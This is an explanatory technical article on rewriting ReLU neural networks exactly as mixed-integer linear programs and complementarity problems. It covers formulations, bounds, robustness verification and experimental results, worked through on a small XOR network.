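# Rewriting neural networks exactly as integer programs, complementarity problems, linear regions and logic circuits

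## What does it mean to rewrite a neural network exactly?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function does something useful, such as naming the digit in an image or predicting the next word of a text. Running the network shows its output for only one input, and the full formula is usually far too long to read. But mathematicians can rewrite some trained networks, without changing any of their outputs, as objects they already know how to study: optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, lists of linear functions that each apply to one part of the input space, decision trees, or circuits of logic gates. They can then use the tools for those objects to study the networks.

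### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, the bias, and puts the total z through a fixed function, the activation. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. In a feedforward network, the simplest design, each layer passes its outputs to the next. Every layer before the last is called a hidden layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

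*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) traces the oldest activation to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. This step function outputs 1 if the neuron's total, z, is above zero and 0 otherwise. The most common activation in the survey is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), turning a negative total into zero and leaving a positive one unchanged. A ReLU neuron is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when it is zero.

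Without activations, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. ReLU adds a bend at each neuron, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on or off, so a finite network has finitely many combinations of on and off neurons, and within each combination the network computes a linear function plus a constant. This makes exact rewriting possible.

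Large language models use a different design, the transformer. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word, and alternates ordinary layers of neurons with attention layers. For each position in the text, an attention layer scores how relevant the other available positions are. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing e^(u_i), for each score u_i, by the sum of e^(u_j) over all the scores. The layer then uses these weights to average vectors from those positions. Softmax is a smooth curve and, as Huchette and colleagues note, not piecewise linear, so the argument from finitely many cases fails at the first attention layer.

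### A network with nine parameters

One small network is enough to show how the translations work:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), for x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

Its inputs fill the unit square. It has two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and an output that adds them with weights 1 and −2. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville made it a standard teaching example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook. These are its values at the four corners and at the centre:

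| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the corners, f is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No linear function can match XOR at all four corners, because the output has to rise with x2 when x1 is 0 and fall with x2 when x1 is 1, but a linear function multiplies x2 by the same coefficient in both cases. The best linear fit to the four corners is the constant 1/2. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the corresponding negative result for single-layer networks in 1969, and interest in neural networks collapsed for some years afterwards.

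*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) explains the choice of weights and biases. Both hidden neurons add the two inputs, so the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), which need the same output, both give a total of 1. As the total goes from 0 through 1 to 2, the output must rise and then fall. The neuron h1 makes the output rise, while h2 stays off until the total passes 1, after which its weight of −2 makes the output fall. The network has nine parameters, with four weights and two biases in the hidden layer and two weights and a zero bias at the output.

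The textbook's network has nine numbers, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a current language model whose weights anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion. The nine were also picked by hand, and the textbook notes that training would not usually produce such tidy integers. Untidy numbers cause no problems for the translations that follow, all of which start from f, but the difference in size does.

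### Which inputs, which arithmetic, how large

An exact reformulation of a neural network is another mathematical description that gives the same output as the network for every input in a stated domain, using a stated arithmetic. A claim of exactness is ambiguous if it leaves out the domain or the arithmetic.

Whether a rewriting is exact depends on the domain. On the unit square, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the ReLU in h1 has no effect and f equals x1 + x2 − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). This shorter formula fails outside the square. At (−1, 0), for example, it gives −1 while f is 0. A smaller domain permits a more drastic rewriting. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) takes |x1 − x2| as the natural continuous version of XOR. This function agrees with f at the four corners of the square, so it is an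 exact reformulation on those four points, but at the centre it gives 0 while f gives 1. Logic gates are also exact only on a limited domain. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) uses ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) as an AND gate, which is correct for inputs of 0 and 1. For inputs of 1 and 0.5, it outputs 0.5, which is not a truth value.

Arithmetic matters because theorems about networks mostly concern real numbers, while computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat a network defined in real arithmetic and the same network running on a chip as different mathematical objects, because the result of a sum on a chip can depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the hardware or even from one run to the next. Rounding can also make a computation exact. Bates builds a transformer by hand and multiplies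 its attention scores by 9999, so that the best match takes nearly all the weight. In real arithmetic, a position that scores one point lower still keeps a weight of about e^(−9999). The usual computer formats round a number that small to zero, which makes the lookup exact on the machine even though it is approximate in real arithmetic.

The definition puts no limit on size, so a reformulation can satisfy it and still be too large to use. Any function whose n inputs are each 0 or 1 can be rewritten exactly as a table with 2^n rows. XOR needs four rows, but a function of a 28 by 28 black-and-white image needs about 10^236, which is too many to write down. A claim that a network is equivalent to a table or tree is therefore of little use without the size of that table or tree.

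### Near relatives that are not exact

An approximation gives outputs close to the network's. You can still use it to prove facts about the network, but only if someone has proved how close the outputs are. For example, if a simpler function's output is always within 0.1 of the network's and never drops below 0.7, the network's output never drops below 0.6.

A relaxation is an easier problem that allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. On the unit square, for example, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. If we keep only those ranges and ignore that both neurons depend on the same inputs, we can conclude only that f lies between −2 and 2, although its true range is 0 to 1. Relaxations are useful because such conclusions are correct even when they are loose. As *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) says of its own method, a property that holds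 for the relaxed network must hold for the original.

In work on explanation, a surrogate is a separate, simpler model trained to imitate the network, so a proof about the surrogate may not hold for the network. Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, which *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines as how accurately it reproduces the network's outputs. They measure fidelity on a sample of inputs, so a surrogate can score perfectly and still differ from the network elsewhere. For example, |x1 − x2| has perfect fidelity to f when tested only at the corners. One can prove that |x1 − x2| is 0 whenever the two inputs are equal, but this is false of f, which is 1 at the centre. Boumazouza and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work that computed formal explanations from surrogate models.

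Optimization researchers use the word "surrogate" differently. In *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026), the surrogate is the network, which replaces some other function inside a larger problem. The translation of the network into constraints is exact, so the constraints keep any errors the network makes in modelling the original function, such as the behaviour of a chemical plant.

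### Guarantees

People want two things from a translation. The logically more demanding one is a proof that the network has some property for every input in a set. The most studied property is local robustness, which holds when the network predicts the same class for every input within a given distance of a chosen input. Global robustness requires this around every input and is much harder to check. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the common compromise, which is to estimate global robustness by testing local robustness around a sample of inputs.

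A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties. It can return a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion, as in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete, but a verifier that meets both can settle every case.

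In the running example, suppose an output of 0.5 or more means class 1, and take the input (1, 0), where f is 1. Let each coordinate move by up to 0.4 without leaving the square. The sum x1 + x2 then lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so h1 does too, and h2 lies between 0 and 0.4. A verifier that uses only these ranges must allow for h1 = 0.6 together with h2 = 0.4, which would give an output of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. No input produces that pair, because h2 is 0 when the sum is 0.6, but the verifier cannot rule it out, so it returns "unknown".

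A complete verifier can treat the two cases of h2 separately. When h2 is off, f equals x1 + x2, and when h2 is on, f equals 2 − (x1 + x2). Both are at least 0.6, so the class never changes and the network is robust at this distance. For a general distance ε, the true minimum is 1 − ε and the bound from the ranges is 1 − 3ε, so the network is robust up to ε = 1/2, but the bound can prove this only up to ε = 1/6. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Complete methods find the exact minimum and maximum of the output, while incomplete methods find bounds that lie outside them, and complete methods usually take more computation. The one doubtful neuron in this example gives two cases, and each further doubtful neuron can double the number.

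Three classes from complexity theory describe how hard this can get. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*). Whether a ReLU network puts some nearby input in a different class is a question in NP, because such an input is itself the proof. Whether the network is robust there is the same question with the answers swapped, so it belongs to coNP. Counting the 0-1 inputs that the network puts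 in class 1 is a problem in #P, and for f the answer is 2.

### Explanations

People also want an explanation, meaning a description of the network that a person can use. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives two broad criteria for an explanation, that it should make sense to its user and that it should reflect the model accurately. An exact reformulation meets the second criterion by definition, at least for outputs on its domain, but it may not meet the first. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) requires low complexity as well as fidelity, and suggests measuring complexity by the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. These measures are only proxies for understanding, but they do rule out explanations that are far too complex for a person to use.

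Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original, and the original would have been interpretable all along. This argument has a gap, because an exact reformulation, such as a decision tree with a million leaves, can match a network everywhere and still be unreadable.

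Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an imitation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe what the model computes. A model of reoffending might use age and criminal history but not race. Because these are correlated with race in the data, an imitation that uses race could predict nearly the same outcomes. The problem remains even when the outputs agree exactly. At the corners of the square, f and |x1 − x2| are the same function, yet f adds the inputs and |x1 − x2| subtracts them. Translations differ in whether they preserve the network's intermediate steps. The constraints in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* do, because they fix the value of every neuron once the input is fixed, but a table of inputs and outputs does not.

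A translation can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If we rewrite an image classifier as many thousands of inequalities, a solver may be able to prove that no small change to the pixels turns a 7 into a 1, but a person who reads the inequalities learns nothing about why the image counted as a 7. The sentence "the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is easy to understand and describes f correctly at the four corners of the square, but it may not hold elsewhere in the square. For example, neither input is 1 at the centre, but the output is still 1.

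## How does a ReLU network become a mixed-integer linear program?

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. This makes it much harder to solve, but whole-number variables can represent choices. A ReLU network needs them only to represent whether each neuron is on or off, because everything else in the network is linear.

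### One neuron, then all of them

Take a neuron with total z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose we know two numbers L < 0 < U such that z always lies between them. Let δ be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then force y to equal max(0, z):

| Inequality | If δ = 1 | If δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ z | y ≥ z | y ≥ z |
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≤ z − L(1 − δ) | y ≤ z | y ≤ z − L |
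| y ≤ Uδ | y ≤ U | y ≤ 0 |

When δ is 1, y ≥ z and y ≤ z give y = z, and y ≥ 0 means that z cannot be negative. The inequality y ≤ U has no effect, because z never exceeds U. When δ is 0, y must be 0, so y ≥ z means that z cannot be positive. The inequality y ≤ z − L now has no effect, because z is never below L. If z is exactly 0, δ can take either value, and y is 0 either way. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove the equivalence with the same two cases in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

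The two inequalities that contain δ are big-M constraints, which are linear inequalities that a 0-1 variable switches on or off using a known bound. To translate a whole network, we write the four inequalities for every hidden neuron, add an equation that computes each z from the previous layer's outputs, and leave the output neuron as a linear equation. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) notes that fixing the model's input fixes every neuron's output at the value the network would compute. The MILP is therefore an exact reformulation of the network, in real arithmetic, on any domain where the bounds L and U hold. It also follows that every allowed input gives a valid solution, whereas in many other MILPs it is hard to find one.

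### Where the bounds come from

If a bound is too tight, the integer program no longer matches the network. In the running example, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) reaches 1 at the corner (1, 1). If U were mistakenly set to 0.5, the constraints would require both h2 ≥ 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5 there. The model would therefore exclude that corner, and a "proof" about all inputs would omit it without warning. Bounds that are too wide keep the model correct in exact arithmetic, but Fang and Serra (2026) warn in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that they cause numerical trouble. For example, if U is a million and a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, a neuron that should be off can output 10.

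Interval arithmetic gives valid bounds with the least computation. The upper bound on z is its value when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The lower bound uses the opposite limits. These bounds are the best possible for the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. In later layers, interval arithmetic ignores the fact that neurons share inputs, and the error builds up. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the big-M coefficients grow exponentially with the number of layers.

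Linear programs give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. We let every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program, and then minimize and maximize z. This relaxation keeps every solution of the MILP, so the results are valid bounds. Suppose the output f of the running example fed one more ReLU. Interval arithmetic bounds f between −2 and 2, so the new neuron could be on or off. The linear programs bound f between 0 and 1, its true range, so the new neuron always outputs f unchanged.

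A neuron whose total never changes sign is called stable and needs no binary variable. If L ≥ 0 we write y = z, and if U ≤ 0 we write y = 0. To save computation, Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. Fischetti and Jo use more computation per neuron. They go layer by layer and find each bound by solving a small MILP that contains only the earlier layers, with a time limit. They then save the bounds for later problems on the same network.

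### Branch and bound on the running example

On the unit square the first neuron is always on, so h1 = x1 + x2. The second neuron has L = −1 and U = 1. One binary variable remains, and the whole network becomes:

- f = x1 + x2 − 2·h2
- h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 ≥ 0
- h2 ≤ x1 + x2 − δ and h2 ≤ δ
- x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and δ equal to 0 or 1

At the input (1, 0) the network outputs 1. If we relax δ and set it to 1/2, the constraints allow any h2 from 0 to 1/2. Choosing h2 = 1/2 gives f = 1 − 1 = 0, so the relaxation allows a false output. Requiring δ to be 0 or 1 prevents this. If δ = 0, the constraint h2 ≤ δ forces h2 to be 0, and if δ = 1, the constraint h2 ≤ x1 + x2 − δ does the same, so f = 1 in both cases.

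MILP solvers use this in branch and bound. The solver first solves the relaxation. If a binary variable takes a fractional value, the solver splits the problem into two branches, fixing that variable at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and solves the relaxation of each. It drops a branch when the branch's constraints contradict each other or when its bound cannot beat the best solution found so far in which every binary variable is 0 or 1.

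The method can also answer the robustness question from the previous section, which allows changes of up to 0.4 around (1, 0). Adding the two upper limits on h2 gives 2·h2 ≤ x1 + x2, so the relaxation gives only the bound f ≥ 0, which does not rule out a value below 0.5. The solver then branches on δ. The branches are the two cases of h2 used in the previous section, and f is at least 0.6 in both.

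Tighter bounds would have made the branching unnecessary. The bounds L = −1 and U = 1 hold for the whole square, but near (1, 0) the sum x1 + x2 stays between 0.6 and 1.4, so we can use L = −0.4 and U = 0.4. Adding the two upper bounds on h2 then gives 2·h2 ≤ x1 + x2 − 0.6, and the first relaxation already proves that f ≥ 0.6.

### Weak and tight formulations

The relaxation can be loose even with the best possible bounds. For the whole square, these are L = −1 and U = 1, and the relaxation still allows the false output at (1, 0). *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) explains the cause with a similar neuron, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) on the unit square. Here L = −1.5 and U = 0.5, so the upper limits are y ≤ x1 + x2 − 1.5δ and y ≤ 0.5δ. At (1, 0) the true output is 0, but δ = 1/2 allows y = 0.25.

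The big-M constraints contain x1 and x2 only through their sum, so they allow the same outputs at (1, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5). In the longer version of their paper, Anderson and colleagues show that the constraints are as tight as possible when the input to a ReLU is a single number, but not when it is a weighted sum. The gap between the relaxation and the true output can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. If a neuron adds n inputs that each range from −1 to 1, and the actual inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows n/2.

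Their remedy is to write one inequality for every subset I of the inputs:

y ≤ Σ(i in I) w_i·(x_i − l_i·(1 − δ)) + (b + Σ(i not in I) w_i·u_i)·δ

Here w_i is the weight on input x_i, b is the bias, and l_i and u_i are the values of x_i that make w_i·x_i smallest and largest. For x1 + x2 − 1.5, the full subset and the empty subset give the two big-M limits. The other two subsets give y ≤ x1 − 0.5δ and y ≤ x2 − 0.5δ. At (1, 0), the second of these becomes y ≤ −0.5δ, so y must be 0 because it cannot be negative. Anderson and colleagues call this formulation ideal because the binary variable is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set. No linear inequalities can give a tighter relaxation of a single neuron.

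This formulation needs 2^n inequalities for a neuron with n inputs, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant. For a neuron that reads all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, that is about 10^236 inequalities. A solver can instead start with the big-M form and add an inequality only when the current relaxed solution violates it. The most violated inequality is easy to find because each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, depending on whether it belongs to I, and we can pick the smaller term for each input separately.

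Anderson and colleagues tested this on 100 robustness questions about a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images. Each pixel value, between 0 and 1, could change by up to 0.1. With the added inequalities, the solver Gurobi took 174 seconds on average, compared with 1,233 seconds for the big-M form with Gurobi's own general-purpose improvements. The big-M form exceeded the 30-minute limit on 79 of the 100 questions. An alternative that is equally tight because it gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs took 890 seconds.

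Tight descriptions of single neurons still do not combine into a tight description of a network. In the running example, the ideal form adds h2 ≤ x1 and h2 ≤ x2, which removes the false output at (1, 0) but changes nothing at the centre of the square. Linear inequalities that allow two points also allow every point between them. The centre lies halfway between (0, 0), where h2 is 0, and (1, 1), where h2 is 1, so the inequalities must allow h2 = 1/2 at the centre. This gives f = 0 where the network outputs 1, and only branching removes that value.

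*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) introduces formulations between the big-M and ideal forms. It divides a neuron's inputs into N groups, gives each group's partial sum its own variable, and writes the tightest description in terms of those sums. Using one group gives the big-M form, using one group per input gives the ideal form, and splitting a group always makes the relaxation tighter. The paper recommends grouping inputs whose weighted values have similar sizes, because a large term otherwise dominates a small one. Compared with big-M, these formulations solved 25% more problems within an hour and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems solved.

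### Posing a question

The constraints only describe the network. A user specifies the problem to solve by adding limits on the input and an objective or a further condition, so the same constraints can serve several purposes.

For local robustness, the user limits each input to within ε of its original value and requires some other class to score at least as high as the correct one. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is robust there, and any solution it finds is an input the network gets wrong. Anderson and colleagues instead maximize the wrong class's score minus the right one's, which lets the solver stop as soon as its upper bound drops below zero, without computing the exact maximum.

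To find the distance to the nearest misclassified input, the user minimizes the distance subject to the constraint that the network outputs a wrong class. For the running example at (1, 0), this gives the limit of 1/2 found earlier. To find the worst-case output, the user minimizes or maximizes the output over the allowed inputs.

The objective can also be a hidden neuron's activation. Fischetti and Jo computed the images that most strongly activate individual neurons in a small digit classifier and proved them optimal, but the images showed no recognizable pattern. In *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) looked for the few pixels that could raise a digit's score the most, using one extra binary variable per pixel to count them. A network trained on only 100 pixels chosen this way reached about 91% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.7% for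 the same design trained on all 784.

### The first experiments

In 2017, Fischetti and Jo tested a general-purpose solver on five MNIST networks, which had between 24 and 70 hidden ReLUs and classified 93% to 96% of test images correctly. For each of 100 images, they looked for the smallest total change to the pixels that would make the network classify the image as a particular wrong digit, with a score at least 20% above all others. The solver had 300 seconds per search on a laptop. It needed about one second for the 24-ReLU network. For the 70-ReLU network, it finished only 7% of the searches with its standard bounds and 67% with the tightened ones, not counting the time spent on tightening. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough to cause a misclassification. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons took an hour or more.

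Tjeng and colleagues reached far larger networks in the same year, partly by asking an easier question. They restricted each pixel to a small range around its original value and computed all bounds for that range only, as in the second calculation for the running example. Most neurons then turned out to be stable. These are their MNIST results for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image:

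| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs (mean) | Seconds per image (mean) | Images misclassified or open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, trained on attack images | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 4.21% to 7.21% |
| Large convolutional, trained on a provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 2.73% to 2.74% |
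| Two layers of 200, trained on attack images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 9.74% |
| One layer of 500, trained on a provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 14.36% to 30.81% |

A single percentage in the table means that the solver settled every test image, and a range means that it ran out of time on some. For the first network, a strong attack had found errors on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82%. The solver showed that it was exactly 4.38%.

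The number of undecided neurons predicts the solving time much better than the size of the network. The network with 500 ReLUs took nearly seven times as long per image as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks differ only in training, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. For the faster one, at least half the images needed no branching. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the faster network's bounds over all possible images instead of over each image's neighbourhood, its average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. When they replaced L and U with a single symmetric bound, it rose to 4,598 seconds.

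Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the solver took 15 seconds per image and ran out of time on 0.31% of them. But the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test photographs. A MILP solver can therefore handle a network of that size if training has made nearly all its neurons stable, but this result is little evidence of whether it can handle accurate networks of the same size.

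### Networks inside larger optimization models

Much of the recent work on these encodings concerns networks used inside larger optimization models as surrogates for a cost or a physical process. Fang and Serra describe two basic forms, in which the network's output is either a quantity with a limit, such as resource use, or part of the objective, such as profit. Packages such as OMLT and Gurobi Machine Learning now write the constraints automatically. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes big-M as still the most widely used formulation.

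An exact encoding can make a network's mistakes matter more. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) observes that an optimizer searches for extreme points, so it tends to find the places where the network is wrong in a favourable direction. The chosen plan then satisfies the constraint as the network predicts it but breaks the real one. The paper's method uses held-out data to estimate the network's prediction error and tightens the constraint by that margin. Under an independence assumption, the plan satisfies the real constraint with at least the probability the user chose.

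The other problem is the number of binary variables. Inserting a ReLU network turns a model with only continuous variables into a mixed-integer one (*DCEmbed*, 2026). Modern encodings such as *EnerGNN* (2026) therefore create binaries only for neurons whose bounds have opposite signs. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the count for activations with many linear pieces. It numbers the pieces in binary code instead of using the common encoding of one binary per piece, so 16 pieces need only 4 variables. This halved the number of binaries for an MNIST network. ReLU has only two pieces, so the method needs one binary per neuron, the same as the big-M form, and the savings come with activations that have more pieces.

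It also helps to choose a network that is easy to encode. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) mentions exact transformations that preserve the network's function while reducing the big-M coefficients or the number of binaries. A simple way to preserve the function is to rescale a neuron, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) changes the training to make the relaxation tighter. Plate and colleagues measured a trade-off in which the redundancy that people often want in a network makes the resulting optimization problems harder to solve.

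### When a plain linear program is enough

Some questions need no binary variables. Suppose we want the maximum of f on the unit square and keep only the lower limits h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1 and h2 ≥ 0. Since h2 enters f with weight −2, maximizing f lowers h2 to the larger of the two limits, which is exactly ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), so the linear program returns the correct maximum, 1. If we minimize f instead, h2 can increase without limit, and the answer is minus infinity.

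Pipada Sunil Kumar, Pourmousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling*, state the general condition. The linear program is exact if the larger problem minimizes the network's output and every weight after the first layer is nonnegative. Raising a hidden neuron above its true value then never lowers the output, so each neuron takes its true value. If only the later layers have nonnegative weights, only the earlier layers need binary variables. However, a network with nonnegative weights after the first layer can represent only convex functions, meaning functions whose graph between any two of its points never rises above the straight line joining them.

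The test case was a company that bids in a Danish electricity reserve market and must predict what it will have to pay customers to shift their consumption. The model used the network once for each of 24 hours. With 80 hidden neurons per network, the linear program took 56 milliseconds on average, while the MILP reached its one-hour limit with a large gap between its best solution and its bound. With 400 neurons, the linear program still took under a second. The MILP used a different network, with unrestricted weights, which had fitted the training data better. The convex network, whose weights were restricted, still led to slightly higher profits, even though the true cost function is not convex. *ICNN-enhanced 2SP* (2025) and *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) use convex networks for the same reason, in planning under uncertainty and in driving.

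Pipada Sunil Kumar and colleagues also tested two earlier linear programs that accept any weights and add a penalty to the objective to keep the neurons' values low. The penalty failed in the low-price scenarios, which are the most common. The optimizer set hidden neurons to values the network would never produce, so the predicted cost of the customers' flexibility was zero, and it bid as much flexibility as it could. The company would have lost 514 kroner on average, whereas the exact linear program earned 226.

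## How does a ReLU network become a complementarity problem?

A linear complementarity problem (LCP) describes a ReLU neuron by two nonnegative numbers, at least one of which must be zero. It doesn't need the 0-1 variable and two valid bounds that the big-M form needs for every undecided neuron. Engineers already use LCPs to model contact. The force between a robot's foot and the floor and the gap between them are both nonnegative, and at least one of them is always zero. A single LCP can therefore describe both the network that controls a robot and the robot's contact with the floor.

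### The nearest nonnegative number

ReLU(z) is the nonnegative number nearest to z, so it is the h that minimizes ½(h − z)² subject to h ≥ 0. The slope of this function at h is h − z. At the minimum the slope cannot be negative, because a slightly larger h would then do better. If h is above zero, the slope cannot be positive either, because a slightly smaller h would do better. This gives three conditions:

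h ≥ 0, h − z ≥ 0, h·(h − z) = 0

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) derives the form this way. The function is convex, so only its minimum satisfies all three conditions, and the conditions therefore describe ReLU exactly. The slack, s = h − z, is 0 when the neuron is on and −z when it is off.

In the running example at (0.25, 0.25), the totals of the two neurons are 0.5 and −0.5. For the first neuron, h1·(h1 − 0.5) = 0 allows 0 or 0.5, and h1 − 0.5 ≥ 0 excludes 0. For the second, h2·(h2 + 0.5) = 0 allows 0 or −0.5, and h2 ≥ 0 excludes −0.5. So h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and f = 0.5, which is what the network outputs.

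### Stacking the layers

In general, an LCP starts from a square matrix A and a vector q. The task is to find nonnegative vectors h and s such that s = A·h + q and, in every position i, h_i·s_i = 0. To see how several layers fit into one LCP, let f feed one more ReLU, h3 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2). The slacks are:

- s1 = h1 − (x1 + x2)
- s2 = h2 − (x1 + x2 − 1)
- s3 = h3 − h1 + 2·h2

The rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 1), and the inputs x1 and x2 appear only in q. Aydinoglu, Fazlyab and colleagues prove in *Stability Analysis of Complementarity Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) that the same construction works for any feedforward ReLU network. The matrix has ones on the diagonal, zeros above it, and the negated weights of each later hidden layer just below it. Each neuron adds one pair (h_i, s_i), and the network's output is a linear function of the last hidden layer's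 h.

Some LCPs have several solutions or none. Both can happen when a neuron receives its own output. The equation h = ReLU(2h − 1) holds for h = 0 and for h = 1, while h = ReLU(2h + 1) has no solution. In both equations, A is the single number −1. By a classical theorem, an LCP has exactly one solution for every q if A is a P-matrix, meaning that all its principal minors are positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix that remains after deleting some rows and the columns with the same numbers. Deleting them from the network's matrix leaves another triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal. Its determinant is 1, so the network's matrix is a P-matrix.

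We can also see this without the theorem. The first layer's rows contain only the first layer's neurons, so they fix those values. The next layer's rows then fix the next layer's values, and so on to the end, which is the ordinary forward pass. The LCP is an exact reformulation in real arithmetic for every real input, not just those in a bounded domain. Solving it for a fixed input amounts to running the network, but it becomes useful when the input is unknown or the network is part of a larger system.

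### Converting between the forms

The complementarity form and the big-M form are closely related. For the second neuron of the running example on the unit square, h2 and s2 are both at most 1. If δ is a 0-1 variable, the inequalities h2 ≤ δ and s2 ≤ 1 − δ force at least one of them to be zero. Substituting s2 = h2 − (x1 + x2 − 1) turns the second inequality into h2 ≤ x1 + x2 − δ. This inequality and h2 ≤ δ are the two big-M constraints from the previous section.

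Control theorists knew the general result long before anyone applied it to ReLU networks. Heemels, De Schutter and Bemporad (2001), in *Equivalence of hybrid dynamical models*, compared five ways to describe systems that combine continuous quantities with switching. Three of them correspond to descriptions of a ReLU network. A piecewise-affine system applies a different linear formula, plus a constant, on each polyhedron of states and inputs. A mixed logical dynamical system uses linear inequalities with some 0-1 variables, and a linear complementarity system uses complementary pairs. These are the conversions and their conditions:

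| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed logical | Complementarity | None |
| Complementarity | Mixed logical | Both members of every pair have upper bounds |
| Piecewise affine | Mixed logical | The formulas give one unique result, and states and inputs are bounded |
| Mixed logical | Piecewise affine | The state and input fix every other variable, including the 0-1 variables |

A mixed logical system also cannot express a strict inequality such as x < 0, so a system that jumps at 0 needs a small approximation there. Continuous piecewise-affine systems do not need this approximation, and Heemels and colleagues conclude that all of them have an exact complementarity form. This result covers ReLU networks because they are continuous.

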